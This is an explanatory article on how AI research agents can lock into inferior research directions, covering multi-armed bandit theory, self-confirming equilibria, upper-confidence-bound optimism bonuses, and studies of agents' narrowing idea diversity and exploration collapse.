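# Exploration quotas and novelty incentives for research agendas directed by AI

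## How can an AI that chooses research directions get stuck on the wrong ones?

Exploration quotas and novelty incentives are rules that make a decision-maker spend part of its budget on options it does not currently rate highly. A quota reserves a share of the budget for such options, while a novelty incentive gives credit for trying something unlike what came before. These rules are useful because a decision-maker that funds only the options it rates highest learns nothing about the others, so it may never correct a mistaken low opinion of them. Science foundations and drug companies have long had this problem when choosing projects, and language-model agents now have it too because they have begun to decide which experiments to run.

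A research direction is a family of related projects that someone can fund or neglect as a group. An allocator is the system that decides which directions get resources, usually an AI model and the software around it. Lock-in happens when an allocator keeps neglecting a better direction because its own choices never produce the evidence that would correct the mistake.

In late 2026, how much AI decides about research depends on the level of the decision, and people still make the highest-level ones. *rTaste* (2026), a test of research judgment in AI agents, cites a risk assessment by the evaluation organization METR that found no evidence that any of four frontier labs relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) likewise describes humans as choosing the problems agents work on.

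Agents already make many of the lower-level choices in research. An agent can write far more candidate experiments than there is compute to run, because changing code is quick but training a model with it can take days of GPU time or much longer. *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) therefore adds a dedicated model to select which directions get compute and which are dropped. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), Gusev and Bernal Neira told groups of agents to make progress within a given scope, sometimes as wide as a whole field, but supplied no scientific ideas, so the agents had to find their own topics. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes a system that ran the later training stages of a 30-billion-parameter model for several weeks with no human in the loop. People had set its objective and the space it could search, but within that space the system proposed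 changes, launched runs and decided what to keep. It placed 8th of roughly 4,000 on a public leaderboard.

### The research loop and its three roles

Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) document one such loop in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*. They gave a single language model a research brief, a compute allocation and a persistent log, and left it to improve the design of an image-recognition network for about ten weeks, stepping in only at a few strategic points. On each pass, the model read the log, proposed one change with a written motivation, edited the code and submitted a training run. It then compared the result with the best design so far, kept the change if the result was better, reverted it if not, and recorded the outcome in the log. It got through roughly a hundred hypotheses this way.

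Any AI-directed research loop has a proposer that suggests projects, a selector that decides which ones get resources, and an evaluator that judges the results. Safdar and Saadeldin point out that in older automated machine learning, these were separate components working in a search space that people had fixed in advance. Their own agent held all three roles. It proposed one change at a time and then ran it, so every proposal was automatically selected, and directions it never proposed did not appear in the log as rejected. Gusev and Bernal Neira divided the work a little more and had a fresh agent review every result.

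If an AI system wrongly judges a research direction to be poor, its proposer may never suggest the direction, its selector may pass over it each time, or its evaluator may mark its results down. The risk is greater when one model fills several of these roles. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) argues that weak assumptions were harder to detect in earlier systems that used the same model to generate and evaluate hypotheses. The theory of lock-in mostly concerns the selector and assumes an accurate evaluator, so it shows that an AI can get stuck even when every measurement is right.

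### The bandit model

The standard model of the selector's problem is the multi-armed bandit. A gambler faces a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), each with its own unknown payout rate, and must decide which to play and how often. Each pull may pay out, and it gives information only about the machine pulled. Allied scientists worked on the problem during the Second World War and found it very hard.

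For research, the machines ("arms") are directions and the pulls are projects. The simplest strategy is greedy choice: always pick the direction with the highest current estimate. The usual yardstick for a strategy is regret, the total value lost by comparison with having always picked the best direction. If μ* is the success rate of the best direction and μ(t) is the rate of the direction picked for project t, then the expected regret after T projects is

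regret(T) = T × μ* − [μ(1) + μ(2) + … + μ(T)].

The most important property of regret is how fast it grows with T. A strategy that eventually finds the best direction loses less and less per project, and for the best algorithms regret grows only with the logarithm of T. Under lock-in, regret grows in proportion to T, because the allocator keeps losing the same amount on every project.

The model is enough to show how lock-in happens, but it leaves out a lot. It assumes that rewards arrive immediately, that each clearly belongs to one arm, and that an arm is as rewarding on the thousandth pull as on the first. Real research directions get exhausted, which can end lock-in by itself, because an allocator that notices its favorite failing more often will eventually switch. Real rewards can also arrive years late, which makes lock-in worse.

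### Directions A and B

Suppose an allocator has 100 projects to assign, one after another, to two directions. Many past projects have shown that direction A succeeds 30% of the time. Direction B succeeds 50% of the time, but the allocator has never run a project there, so it has only a prior, which is its estimate of a direction's value before seeing any results from it.

Let that prior be Beta(1,4). A Beta distribution spreads probability over success rates between 0 and 1. Its two numbers work like counts of successes and failures, and each new result adds one to the matching count. The mean is the first number divided by the sum of the two, so the allocator's estimate for B is 1/5, or 20%.

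A greedy allocator compares A's 30% success rate with its 20% estimate for B and picks A. Projects in A provide no information about B, so it makes the same choice each time, and all hundred projects go to A. It gets about 30 successes, where B would have given it about 50. Its expected regret is 100 × 0.5 − 100 × 0.3 = 20 successes, and over a thousand projects it would be 200.

An auditor who compared the allocator's forecasts with its outcomes would find it well calibrated. It forecast a 30% success rate for its projects, and about 30% succeeded. Its one bad forecast was for projects that never took place, so there are no outcomes to check it against.

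The belief that does all this damage is also a weak one. Under Beta(1,4) the chance that B's success rate exceeds some value x is (1 − x)⁴, so the allocator itself puts the chance that B beats A at 0.7⁴, or 24%. Greedy choice ignores that figure because it looks only at the mean. A single success on B would move the belief to Beta(2,4), with a mean of 33%, and B would take the lead. The first project on B would have had an even chance of producing that success. (It would not have settled the matter. One failure right afterwards gives Beta(2,5), with a mean of 29%, and greedy choice goes back to A for good.)

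### Self-confirming equilibrium

Economists call situations like this one self-confirming equilibria. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) studies games in which each player does what is best given their own beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that actually happens in play. The beliefs may still be wrong about what would happen if someone played differently. Repeating the game never produces an observation that contradicts them, so nobody has a reason to change course. The allocator is in this position because it is right about A and wrong about B, and its data never contradict its beliefs.

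The original idea concerns several players guessing at one another's moves. In *Learning and Self-confirming Long-Run Biases*, Battigalli, Francetich and colleagues (2017) prove a version for a single decision-maker facing nature, with a two-armed bandit among their examples. They also consider a decision-maker that dislikes unknown odds. It learns the odds of the actions it keeps taking and stays unsure about the rest, so its dislike favors the familiar action. They call the result a "certainty trap." An allocator with this dislike could pass over B even if its estimate for B were slightly above A's.

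An AI that chooses research directions can get stuck because it tends to correct its overestimates but not its underestimates. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, describe the same asymmetry in how governments judge new policies. A government that overrates a bad policy adopts it, watches it fail and eventually drops it, but a government that underrates a good policy never adopts it and so never discovers the mistake. The AI likewise tests the directions it overrates by pursuing them, so its remaining errors will mostly be about directions it underrates.

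To see how much this matters, Fudenberg and Levine simulated a two-armed bandit with Beta priors, very close to the example of A and B. One option has a known value, equivalent to succeeding half the time, and the other is new. The player calculates perfectly and tries the new option if the possible future gain makes up for the reward it expects to give up now. A discount factor sets how much future rewards count. At 0.9, a reward next period counts for 90% as much as one now, and at 0.5 it counts for half as much. The scores are the share of time the player spends on the truly better option, weighted by the same discounting and averaged over 10,000 runs.

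| Size of the error about the new option | Discount factor | Good option underrated | Bad option overrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believed 40%, truly 60% (or the reverse) | 0.5 | 0.000 | 0.102 |
| Believed 40%, truly 60% (or the reverse) | 0.9 | 0.506 | 0.392 |
| Believed 25%, truly 75% (or the reverse) | 0.5 | 0.000 | 0.061 |
| Believed 25%, truly 75% (or the reverse) | 0.9 | 0.000 | 0.475 |
| Believed 40%, truly 95% (or believed 60%, truly 5%) | 0.9 | 0.965 | 0.706 |

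The player always learns something when it overrates a bad option, but learning is close to all or nothing when it underrates a good one. In the fourth row, the score is zero even though the new option is excellent and the player is fairly patient. Whether the first trial happens depends only on the prior, so the option's true quality has no influence until someone tries it.

A little evidence may also fail to correct a false belief, and can even support it. Fudenberg and Levine describe an international agency that makes two countries grant monopolies to foreign investors. Occasionally one country refuses, all the investment moves to the other, and the agency's statisticians conclude that a country without monopolies gets nothing. If both countries refused together, the investors would stay and both countries would be better off than before. An allocator could similarly misjudge a research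 direction whose projects need shared tools or a minimum scale to work, if it only tries one project at a time.

### When greedy choice fails, and when it succeeds

In the example, a bad prior causes the lock-in, but bad luck can cause it too. In the textbook case, a greedy allocator with no prior preference tries each of two directions once. The better one happens to fail and the worse one happens to succeed, so the allocator never returns to the better one.

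Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) proved in *Bandit Social Learning* that more initial trials do not reliably prevent this. With two unrelated arms, greedy choice has a substantial probability of abandoning the better arm even after many initial samples of each, and its regret grows in proportion to time. The result also covers allocators with separate Beta beliefs about each arm, like the one in the example. Allocators that deliberately lower their estimates out of caution fail about as often.

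*Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) models a stream of customers who each read all earlier reviews and then buy what looks best. This also reasonably describes successive AI sessions that read a shared log and each aim for the best result they can get. In the paper, every customer makes several choices in a row, so each has some reason to experiment early on. Even with this experimentation, failure remained the typical outcome for any fixed number of choices per customer.

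All of this assumes that results from one arm carry no information about another. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, drop that assumption and work out exactly when greedy choice fails. Take the world as it is, with A at 30% and B at 50%, and set beside it an imagined world with A at 30% and B at 20%. In the imagined world A is the best choice. A also pays the same in both worlds, so no quantity of results from A can tell them apart. Slivkins and colleagues call the imagined world a decoy. Formally, if f* gives the true success rates and a* is the truly best arm, a decoy is another set of rates f′, possible as far as the allocator knows, whose best arm a′ satisfies

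f′(a′) = f*(a′) < f*(a*).

A problem with no decoy is "self-identifiable", meaning that once the allocator learns the true rate of an inferior arm, it can work out that the arm is inferior. Greedy choice then succeeds whatever data it starts from, with regret that grows only logarithmically. If a decoy exists and greedy choice starts from one trial of each arm, it has a positive probability of settling permanently on the decoy's best arm. That probability can be very small. It is 100% in the example of A and B, but only because the allocator starts with a prior that matches the decoy world.

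The example would be self-identifiable if the allocator knew that the success rates of A and B add up to 80%. A's 30% would then imply a rate of 50% for B, and greedy choice would switch to B without having run any projects there. Slivkins and colleagues stress that greedy choice deserves little credit in such cases, because any sensible method would also succeed.

Knowing only that A and B are loosely related does not help in the same way. Suppose the allocator knew only that B's rate lies within 25 percentage points of A's. B's rate could then be anywhere from 5% to 55%, which includes the imagined 20%, so the decoy is not ruled out. Slivkins and colleagues find that decoys exist for almost all instances of the standard models in which similar arms have similar payoffs, and for most other common structures too. The main exception they identify is a setting in which circumstances vary a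 great deal from one choice to the next and a simple formula links circumstances to payoffs. Because of that variety, even a greedy allocator gathers evidence across the whole range.

Lock-in is therefore common in theory but not inevitable. Its likelihood in research depends on how much work in one direction reveals about another. Slivkins and colleagues extend their result to choices that yield side observations as well as a payoff. In that setting, a decoy has to match the truth on everything the allocator observes, which is harder than matching only a success rate. A project in direction A can reveal a lot about direction B, for example by borrowing a technique from B and showing that it works, or by failing in a way that only B's central hypothesis explains. An allocator that extracts such details from its logs might correct its estimate of B even while putting all its resources into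 A. It can't do this if it records only whether each project beat the previous best, as a bare keep-or-revert rule does.

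## Do AI research agents in fact narrow their search?

Experiments show that AI research agents tend to produce similar ideas and to settle early on one kind of change. Lock-in is a stronger claim because it also means that the agent is passing over something better. These three claims need separate evidence, though people often treat them as a single finding.

Suppose an allocator tries a few projects in each of directions A and B, then puts the remaining ninety in A. Anyone reading its log can see that the projects are similar and that it soon stopped trying B. Stopping would be sensible if B succeeded 10% of the time and a mistake if B succeeded 50% of the time, but a few early results can look similar in both cases. To show that the allocator missed a better direction, someone has to pursue B and get a result, whether that is another agent, another run of the same agent, or a human researcher.

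### Similar ideas

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, tested similarity on a large scale. They grouped papers by shared references into 155 research areas, such as pancreatic cancer treatment and offshore wind power, across 12 fields. In each run they gave an agent the titles and abstracts of five related "seed" papers and asked for one research idea. The 232,800 runs produced 219,655 usable ideas.

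They used five agent frameworks, software that prompts a language model and passes its output from step to step. The simplest sends the model a single request. In AI Scientist, the model criticizes and revises its own draft, and in ResearchAgent it works in stages, with a scoring step after each. Agent Laboratory simulates a dialogue between a "postdoc" and a "PhD student," and Co-Scientist runs a tournament between competing hypotheses. Every framework's prompts include a request for novelty, such as Agent Laboratory's request for an idea "very innovative and unlike anything seen before."

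Tang and Yang first had a language model reduce every idea and every human paper to its research question and method, to keep writing style from affecting the result. They then used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts about similar things get similar lists. The distance between two texts is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their lists. It is 0 when the lists point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. Breadth is the average distance over all pairs of ideas in a research area.

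| Source of ideas | Breadth | Distance from seed papers | Next-year frontier keywords covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single request | 0.546 | 0.265 | 33.1% |
| AI Scientist | 0.548 | 0.320 | 32.8% |
| ResearchAgent | 0.570 | 0.313 | 23.4% |
| Agent Laboratory | 0.541 | 0.382 | 25.0% |
| Co-Scientist | 0.563 | 0.328 | 28.2% |
| All AI ideas | 0.554 | 0.322 | 28.5% |
| Human papers | 0.599 | 0.410 | 36.5% |

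AI ideas were 7.5% less spread out than human papers from the same areas, and the gap appeared in every field except mathematics. They also stayed closer to their seed papers than later human papers that cited at least one of those seeds. (This comparison is a little unfair to the agents, since a paper can cite another in passing and be about something else.)

The last column shows coverage of the 10% of keywords that appeared most often in the field's papers the following year. Agent Laboratory moved farther from its seed papers than a single request did, and almost as far as human researchers, yet it covered fewer of these keywords than the single request. But this column measures agreement with human fashion, so an agent that pursued a good direction everyone else was neglecting would score badly.

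The breadth gap is hard to interpret because embedding distance has no natural unit. Suppose that two projects in the same direction are 0.5 apart on average, and two projects in different directions are 0.7 apart. An allocator that splits 100 projects evenly between directions A and B then has a breadth of about 0.60. If it puts 84 in A and 16 in B, its breadth is about 0.55. Those figures are close to the human and AI averages, so the small gap between them could reflect a large shift in allocation. It could also mean that every idea moved slightly closer to every other and no direction lost any projects. Breadth also doesn't depend on how often projects in B succeed, so it can't show whether B was worth pursuing.

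Part of the gap may come from the setup. For each set of five abstracts, the open models generated up to twenty ideas, one per pairing of framework and model, whereas human authors start from different data, equipment and training.

Four of the five language models were also small open ones, with 8 to 35 billion parameters. The fifth, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, accounted for only about 1% of the runs, and stronger models have come out since. Its ideas were the narrowest, with a breadth of 0.518 against 0.585 for the matching human papers, so greater capability does not obviously broaden the search. Tang and Yang also scored each idea by the citations of the 20 human papers nearest to it, and only GPT-5.4 matched later human work on this score. This is weak evidence, since the score has a correlation of only 0.155 with a paper's own citations, but it suggests that an agent's ideas can be both concentrated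 and well chosen.

The ideas differed from their five seed papers mostly in method. About 90% used a method absent from those papers, but only 10.5% posed a research question absent from them. An allocator that relies on such a proposer will receive many projects, few of which take a new direction.

All of this evidence supports the claim that agents' ideas are similar. It can't show that a search stopped early, because each run produced only one idea. It also can't show that the agents missed something better, because nobody carried the ideas out.

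### Narrowing within a run

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automating ML for Science*, studied agents that did carry out their ideas. They gave four commercial coding agents the paper, code and training data for each of 20 published machine-learning benchmarks from 11 scientific domains. The agents had 12 hours and eight GPUs to beat the best published model. At least one of them succeeded on every benchmark.

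In the logs, Zhong and colleagues noticed a pattern they call exploration collapse. An agent tries varied ideas in the early rounds, finds something that works, and spends the rest of the run adjusting minor settings around it. For example, it may find within the first hour that a different activation function (a small component of a neural network) helps, and then tune learning rates and random seeds until time runs out. Zhong and colleagues did not quantify the collapse, but they sorted the methods of three agents into categories. The most common category for all three was tuning hyperparameters, which are settings, such as the learning rate, that a researcher picks before training.

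He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the narrowing directly in *Beneath the Diff*. Their loop uses the same keep-or-revert rule as Safdar and Saadeldin's and tests each change to the training code in a run of up to five minutes. They ran it for hundreds of rounds on four language-model tasks, mostly with Claude Opus 4.7 proposing the changes.

The text of the code changes stayed about as varied as it had been at the start, but their purposes became much more alike. When He and colleagues grouped one-sentence descriptions of the changes by meaning, the number of active groups fell by 50 to 70% over 500 rounds. They call this algorithmic mode collapse. They also sorted the changes into nine types, such as optimizer, architecture and data, and calculated the entropy of the mix,

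H = −Σ p(c) × ln p(c),

where p(c) is the share of type c among the 20 most recently accepted changes. On one task H fell from 1.76 at round 30 to 1.18 at round 300, which is like going from 5.8 equally common types to 3.3. On another task, 74% of accepted changes by round 200 adjusted the optimizer or the learning-rate schedule, often by trivial amounts, such as lengthening a warm-up phase from 200 steps to 220. A longer search did not correct itself either. In a single run of 1,000 rounds, H fell to 0.94.

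He and colleagues attribute the collapse to a feedback loop. Language models propose familiar types of change more often, and small, safe changes are more likely to pass the keep-or-revert test. The model then reads the accepted changes before making its next proposals, and imitates them. Suppose that 60% of proposals are tuning and the test accepts half of those, while 40% are structural and it accepts a fifth. Tuning then makes up 79% of accepted changes. If the model copies that mix in its next proposals, tuning's share of accepted changes rises to 90%. This crowds out structural changes that would bring large gains after two or three attempts, along with the useless ones.

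These two studies support the claim that the search narrows early. Whether that does harm depends on what else there was to find. A good search should also narrow once it has found the best option, and a focused search sometimes does better than a broad one.

### Better options that agents missed

He and colleagues built a version of their loop that favored underused types of change and rejected near-duplicates of recent ones. After 300 rounds, it had gained almost as much as the ordinary loop on the score both were trying to raise. But on fresh tests that neither loop had used, the diverse version kept 67% of its gain, compared with 41% for the ordinary loop.

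The ordinary loop therefore missed better changes. The fault was in the evaluator, because the score available to the loop rated the two sets of changes about equally. More trials of the neglected types would have done little to shift the loop toward them. This differs somewhat from the problem of directions A and B, where every measurement is right but the allocator lacks the ones it needs.

The study also included a baseline that drew changes at random from a list of the model's first-round proposals. It gained about half as much as the ordinary loop on the visible score, but on separate tests its gains work out to 81 to 98% of the ordinary loop's, depending on the task. Choosing each change in light of earlier results therefore mostly improved the visible score, with less benefit on the separate tests.

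Zhong and colleagues give the most direct evidence of missed directions, because they ran some problems several times. In one benchmark, PFDelta, the task is to build a model that predicts how power flows through an electricity grid. Large gains depended on a non-obvious change to the training objective, which Claude Opus found in only two of four runs with the same setup. Those two runs cut the error by about 65%, and the other two by about 30%.

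Zhong and colleagues' agents also did better when told to search more widely. The instructions were to review the literature first, run ambitious experiments before safe ones, and check every hour whether they had drifted into tuning. Average improvement rose from 10.4% to 20.1% for Claude Opus and from 4.4% to 8.1% for OpenAI's Codex. On CarbonGlobe, a carbon-forecasting benchmark, Claude without the instructions combined 14 copies of the existing type of model and cut the error by 14.7%. With them, it switched to a different architecture and cut the error by 35.3%, using about an eighth of the training compute. Some of the average gain must have come from something other than wider search, however, since the instructions also told the agents how to keep their GPUs busy.

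More time did not reliably help, even with the instructions in place. In a three-day run on a harder version of the power-grid problem, Claude spent the last 60 hours tuning learning rates and cut error by 88%. Codex used the network's prediction as the starting guess for a conventional equation solver and cut error by 99.5%, although its method took about 16 times as long per prediction. In three days on CarbonGlobe, neither agent rediscovered the architecture that Claude had found in 12 hours.

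These runs show that agents left better options unexplored, and roughly how good those options were. With only one to four runs per case, they provide little evidence of how often this happens. An agent may miss an option because it considered the option and rated it too low, as with direction B, or because it never thought of it. A worse final result is consistent with both. Only the first is lock-in as the bandit model describes it, and raising the agent's estimate of an option does nothing if the agent hasn't thought of that option.

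### Narrowing across whole fields

The studies of whole fields cover human researchers who use AI or work on it. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024, later published in *Nature*) examined 41.3 million natural-science papers and identified 310,957 of them as using AI. The study placed batches of papers in an embedding space and measured the diameter of the region each batch covered. The median diameter was 4.63% smaller for papers using AI. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests that researchers were working on the same popular topic without building on each other's results.

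The most likely cause of the narrowing is the availability of data. Hao and colleagues found that AI use clusters in topics with abundant data, while a topic's earlier impact and funding made almost no difference. Researchers also have a personal reason to work on these topics, since those who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't. But the study cannot establish that AI caused the narrowing, and most of the AI it covers is older machine learning rather than agents that propose research.

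*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) is more favorable, reporting that papers that adopt AI score higher on novelty and citations, depending on how they use it. This can be true even if AI narrows research overall, because a paper can combine ideas in a way nobody had tried before while hundreds of others published that year do something very similar.

Concentration has also grown in computer science, according to Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*. They took the ten most distinctive keywords from each of 7.2 million abstracts and calculated a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every keyword is equally common and approaches 1 if a few keywords dominate. It was flat from 1990 until 2017, the year researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. By 2025 it had risen from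 0.26 to 0.33. Researchers moved as well as keywords: of 918,862 switches between AI, systems and theory, 53.81% ended in AI. (If moves into and out of AI had balanced, the share could not have exceeded half.)

Lu and colleagues go further and argue that each breakthrough uses up the variety of ideas that the next one needs. They count the nouns in active use and find that the number rises after a breakthrough, then drops below what their growth curve predicts. Nouns are a crude measure of ideas, since a line of work can continue under a new name. Lu and colleagues also accept that nobody can yet tell which neglected work will lead to the next breakthrough. Their data therefore support the claim that research becomes more similar, but do not show whether the field is missing something better.

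As Lu and colleagues note, neural networks spent decades as a minority program after most of the field gave up on them. We know the majority was wrong because some researchers kept working on neural networks anyway and eventually got results. A single allocator that shared the majority's view and controlled the whole budget would not have funded that work.

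## How do optimism bonuses work, and what do they cost?

An optimism bonus is an amount the allocator adds to a direction's estimate, with more added when the estimate is more uncertain. The allocator still picks the highest score, but the score now reflects how good a direction could plausibly be. A direction with few results can therefore beat one with a better record. The bonus gives weight to possibilities such as the 24% chance that B was better in the example of directions A and B, which greedy choice ignored.

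### The upper confidence bound

The best-known version is the upper confidence bound, or UCB. The statisticians Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins devised the first rules of this kind in 1985, but their scores were hard to compute. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, gave a much simpler one. The allocator tries every direction once, and from then on it picks the direction with the highest value of

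score = estimate + √(2 ln t / n).

The estimate is the direction's average result so far, t is the number of projects in all directions, and n is the number in this direction. Dividing by n makes the bonus shrink as results from this direction come in. The natural logarithm of t makes the bonus of a neglected direction rise slowly while the allocator works elsewhere.

Suppose an allocator has run 100 projects. It ran 90 in A, with 27 successes, and 10 in B, with 2 successes. B really succeeds half the time, so this was bad luck, of a kind that happens about 5% of the time. Greedy choice would stay with A. The UCB scores are

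A: 0.30 + √(2 × 4.61 / 90) = 0.30 + 0.32 = 0.62

B: 0.20 + √(2 × 4.61 / 10) = 0.20 + 0.96 = 1.16

so the next project goes to B. A success rate can't be 116%, of course. The score is that high because the formula uses a very strict standard of proof, and ten results rule out almost nothing by that standard. The standard comes from Hoeffding's inequality, under which the average of n results falls short of the true rate by more than a with probability at most e^(−2na²). Substituting the bonus for a gives 1/t⁴, which is one in 100 million at t = 100. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accordingly describes the bonus as a high-probability upper bound on the estimation error.

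If B now succeeds at its true rate of 50%, its estimate catches up with A's after about five more projects. If B's true rate were instead 20%, the allocator would run about 44 more projects in B before going back to A, and would lose about four successes by doing so.

The UCB formula contains no prior, and its bonus depends only on trial counts, so an allocator whose prior rates B as worthless has to try it as often as one with no prior view. This is the main attraction of UCB as a remedy for lock-in.

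### Logarithmic regret, and the least exploration that works

Auer and colleagues proved a limit on how often the rule picks a worse direction. If that direction's success rate is Δ below the best one's, then over T projects the rule picks it on average at most

8 ln T / Δ² + 4.3

times. The proof starts from the fact that the rule can pick the worse direction only if the best direction's average is implausibly low, the worse direction's average is implausibly high, or the worse direction's bonus is still more than half of Δ. Implausible averages are so rare that they account for only about four picks, however long the search runs. The bonus drops to half of Δ after 8 ln T / Δ² tries. Each of these picks costs Δ, so regret also grows with the logarithm of T.

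For A and B, Δ is 0.2. The limit is about 1,850 projects in A out of 10,000 and about 2,770 out of a million, so making the search 100 times longer raises the limit by only about 50%.

The limit on projects in A is uninformative for short searches. For 100 projects it is more than 900, and it doesn't fall below the total number of projects until about 1,460. The rule does better than this limit guarantees. If the allocator starts with no data and both directions succeed at exactly their true rates, it puts about 29 of the first 100 projects in A and 71 in B. That yields about 44 successes, compared with 30 for an allocator that always chose A and 50 for one that always chose B.

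Lai and Robbins also worked out how little exploration any method can get away with. Their bound applies to methods that are reliable, meaning that regret grows more slowly than any power of T on every problem of the type in question. In the long run, such a method must try each inferior direction at least ln T / D times, where

D = p ln(p/p*) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p*)),

p is the inferior direction's success rate and p* is the best one's. D measures how quickly results at rate p build up evidence that the true rate is not p*. When two rates are close together, D is small and the method needs many trials to tell them apart.

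The bound is most informative when the allocator's low opinion of B is correct. Suppose B really succeeds 20% of the time and A 30%. D is then 0.026, and a reliable allocator still has to put about 360 of 10,000 projects into B, at a cost of about 36 successes. Greedy choice saves those 36. But if B's true rate is 50%, greedy choice loses 2,000 successes over the same period, and nothing in its data tells it which of the two worlds it is in. (The bound is exact only as T grows without limit, so these figures are approximate.)

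The standard bonus is well above this minimum. Auer and colleagues also tried a smaller bonus that accounts for the spread of the results. It did substantially better in nearly all their tests, although they could not prove a regret limit for it. With this bonus, B would score 0.54 in the example and A 0.41. B would still get the next project, but if it kept succeeding only 20% of the time, the allocator would stop choosing it after 16 more projects instead of 44. A simpler rule, which picks at random with a probability that declines over time, was usually the best when well tuned. Its performance dropped quickly when it was badly tuned, and no single setting worked well on every problem.

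### Evidence from hiring

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2020) applied UCB to resume screening. A firm learns how good an applicant is only by interviewing them, so it can underestimate some group of applicants indefinitely. The study used 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in areas such as consulting and data science. The company's recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based on their resumes, and about one in ten interviews led to a hire.

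Li and colleagues trained a model on interviews from 2016 and 2017 to predict whether an applicant would be hired. They then replayed the applications from January 2018 to April 2019 in rounds of 100, retraining the model on new outcomes after each round. One version was greedy and picked the applicants with the highest predictions, while the other added an optimism bonus to the predictions.

They could not build this bonus by counting tries, since each applicant is a new person. They measured instead how much an applicant differed from those already in the data:

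bonus = 1.96 × √((x − x̄)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − x̄)).

Here x is the applicant's recorded features, such as degrees, work history and demographics, and x̄ is the average applicant's features. V measures how much the features have varied in the data so far. An applicant gets a large bonus for a feature that few earlier interviewees had. Each interview with a similar person adds to V and reduces the bonus for the next such applicant.

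| Who selected the interviewees | Share hired | Share Black or Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Model without bonus | 32% | 4.2% |
| Model with bonus | 27% | 24.3% |

The model without a bonus chose applicants much better than the recruiters did, but it picked fewer than half as many Black and Hispanic applicants, who submitted 13% of all applications. The model with a bonus selected far more of them for interviews, and its hire rate was still well above the recruiters'.

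The bonus appears to have lowered the hiring rate by five percentage points, although the estimates are noisy and Li and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two models. The two were level by the end of the period. In the real data, the bonus widened the search with a modest apparent loss in hires, but 16 months were too short to show any gain from what the model learned.

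That gain appeared only in a simulation. Li and colleagues made one group's applicants improve steadily during 2018, until every one of them would have been hired. The model with a bonus detected the improvement much sooner than the model without one, and its lead was largest when the model without a bonus rarely picked the improving group. When they made a group's quality fall instead, the model with a bonus sharply cut its interviews with that group. They also tried a quota that required the model without a bonus to match the mix of the applicant pool. Its hire rate dropped to about 10%. They think this is because the quota required it to pick about one Black or Hispanic applicant from every round of 100, however strong or weak that round's candidates were.

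The hire rates for the two models are estimates, because many of the applicants they selected were never interviewed. For those applicants, Li and colleagues used the outcomes of similar applicants who were. This is reliable only if recruiters weren't spotting good candidates from details missing in the data. There was little sign that they were, since applicants picked by strict recruiters did no better than those picked by lenient ones. "Success" also means that the company's own interviewers approved of the person, so any bias they had would carry over into both models.

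Optimism bonuses are harder to apply to research than to hiring. The company had thousands of past interviews to learn from and described every applicant with the same short list of features, but a new research direction may differ from earlier ones in a way that no existing feature captures. A proposer also has to suggest a research direction before it can receive a bonus, whereas job applicants come forward on their own.

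### Swapping the rule inside a research agent

In *PRIMESCIENTIST*, Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026) compared allocation rules inside an AI research agent that keeps a tree of research plans. One language model, the reflector, reads the latest results and proposes up to three new plans that branch from an existing one. A second model carries out a chosen plan by writing code, running experiments and analyzing the results. Both models share a budget of 1.5 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), so more planning leaves fewer tokens for experiments.

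In one set of runs, Yu and colleagues changed only the rule for picking the next branch. They compared their own rule with UCT, the standard bonus, which applies the UCB formula at each fork of a tree. Their rule picks each branch with probability proportional to its average result raised to the power 1/r, where r is the share of the budget left. The power is capped at 10. If branch A averages 0.30 and branch B 0.20, B gets 40% of the picks at the start, 31% when half the budget is gone, and under 2% when a tenth is left.

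| Rule | Average reward over eight tasks |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.546 |
| Standard bonus (UCT) | 0.551 |
| Greedy | 0.563 |
| Budget-adaptive | 0.598 |

Four of the tasks were to rediscover published findings about AI models, and four were to make a program run faster. The budget-adaptive rule beat UCT on seven tasks and tied on the eighth, which is unlikely to be all luck. The other differences are too small to mean much with only one search per task. In a second comparison, with a smaller model and two or three searches per task, the adaptive rule again came first, with 0.537. Strongly greedy sampling scored 0.507, random choice 0.502, and a fixed compromise between the two 0.452. There is no obvious reason for a compromise to do worse than both extremes, so noise probably explains part of that ranking.

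UCT's weak result is probably due to the short searches. The adaptive rule made only 10 to 16 attempts per task, and the other rules had the same budget. When a branch has had three of the ten attempts at its fork, its bonus is 1.24, while rewards on these tasks range from 0 to 1. The bonus then outweighs the results, so UCT spreads its attempts almost evenly, much as random choice does.

The test also limited what a bonus could do. Under all four rules, the agent permanently dropped any new plan whose result was more than 0.05 below its parent's average, so it could not retry a plan that had merely been unlucky, however large the plan's bonus would have become. The reflector's instructions also helped greedy choice somewhat by calling for plans based on fundamentally different hypotheses.

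### Too many directions to try

PrimeScientist's attempts took minutes. When one project takes months, the requirement to try everything becomes very expensive. An allocator that can finish 40 projects a year and knows of 200 directions would need five years to try each of them once, and only then would the UCB formula start to apply. (The bonus also shrinks only when results arrive, so slow directions keep a large one.)

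The Lai–Robbins minimum applies to each inferior direction separately, so the total grows with the number of inferior directions. If one direction succeeds 50% of the time and fifty others succeed 30% of the time, a reliable method has to devote about 5,600 of its first 10,000 projects to the inferior ones.

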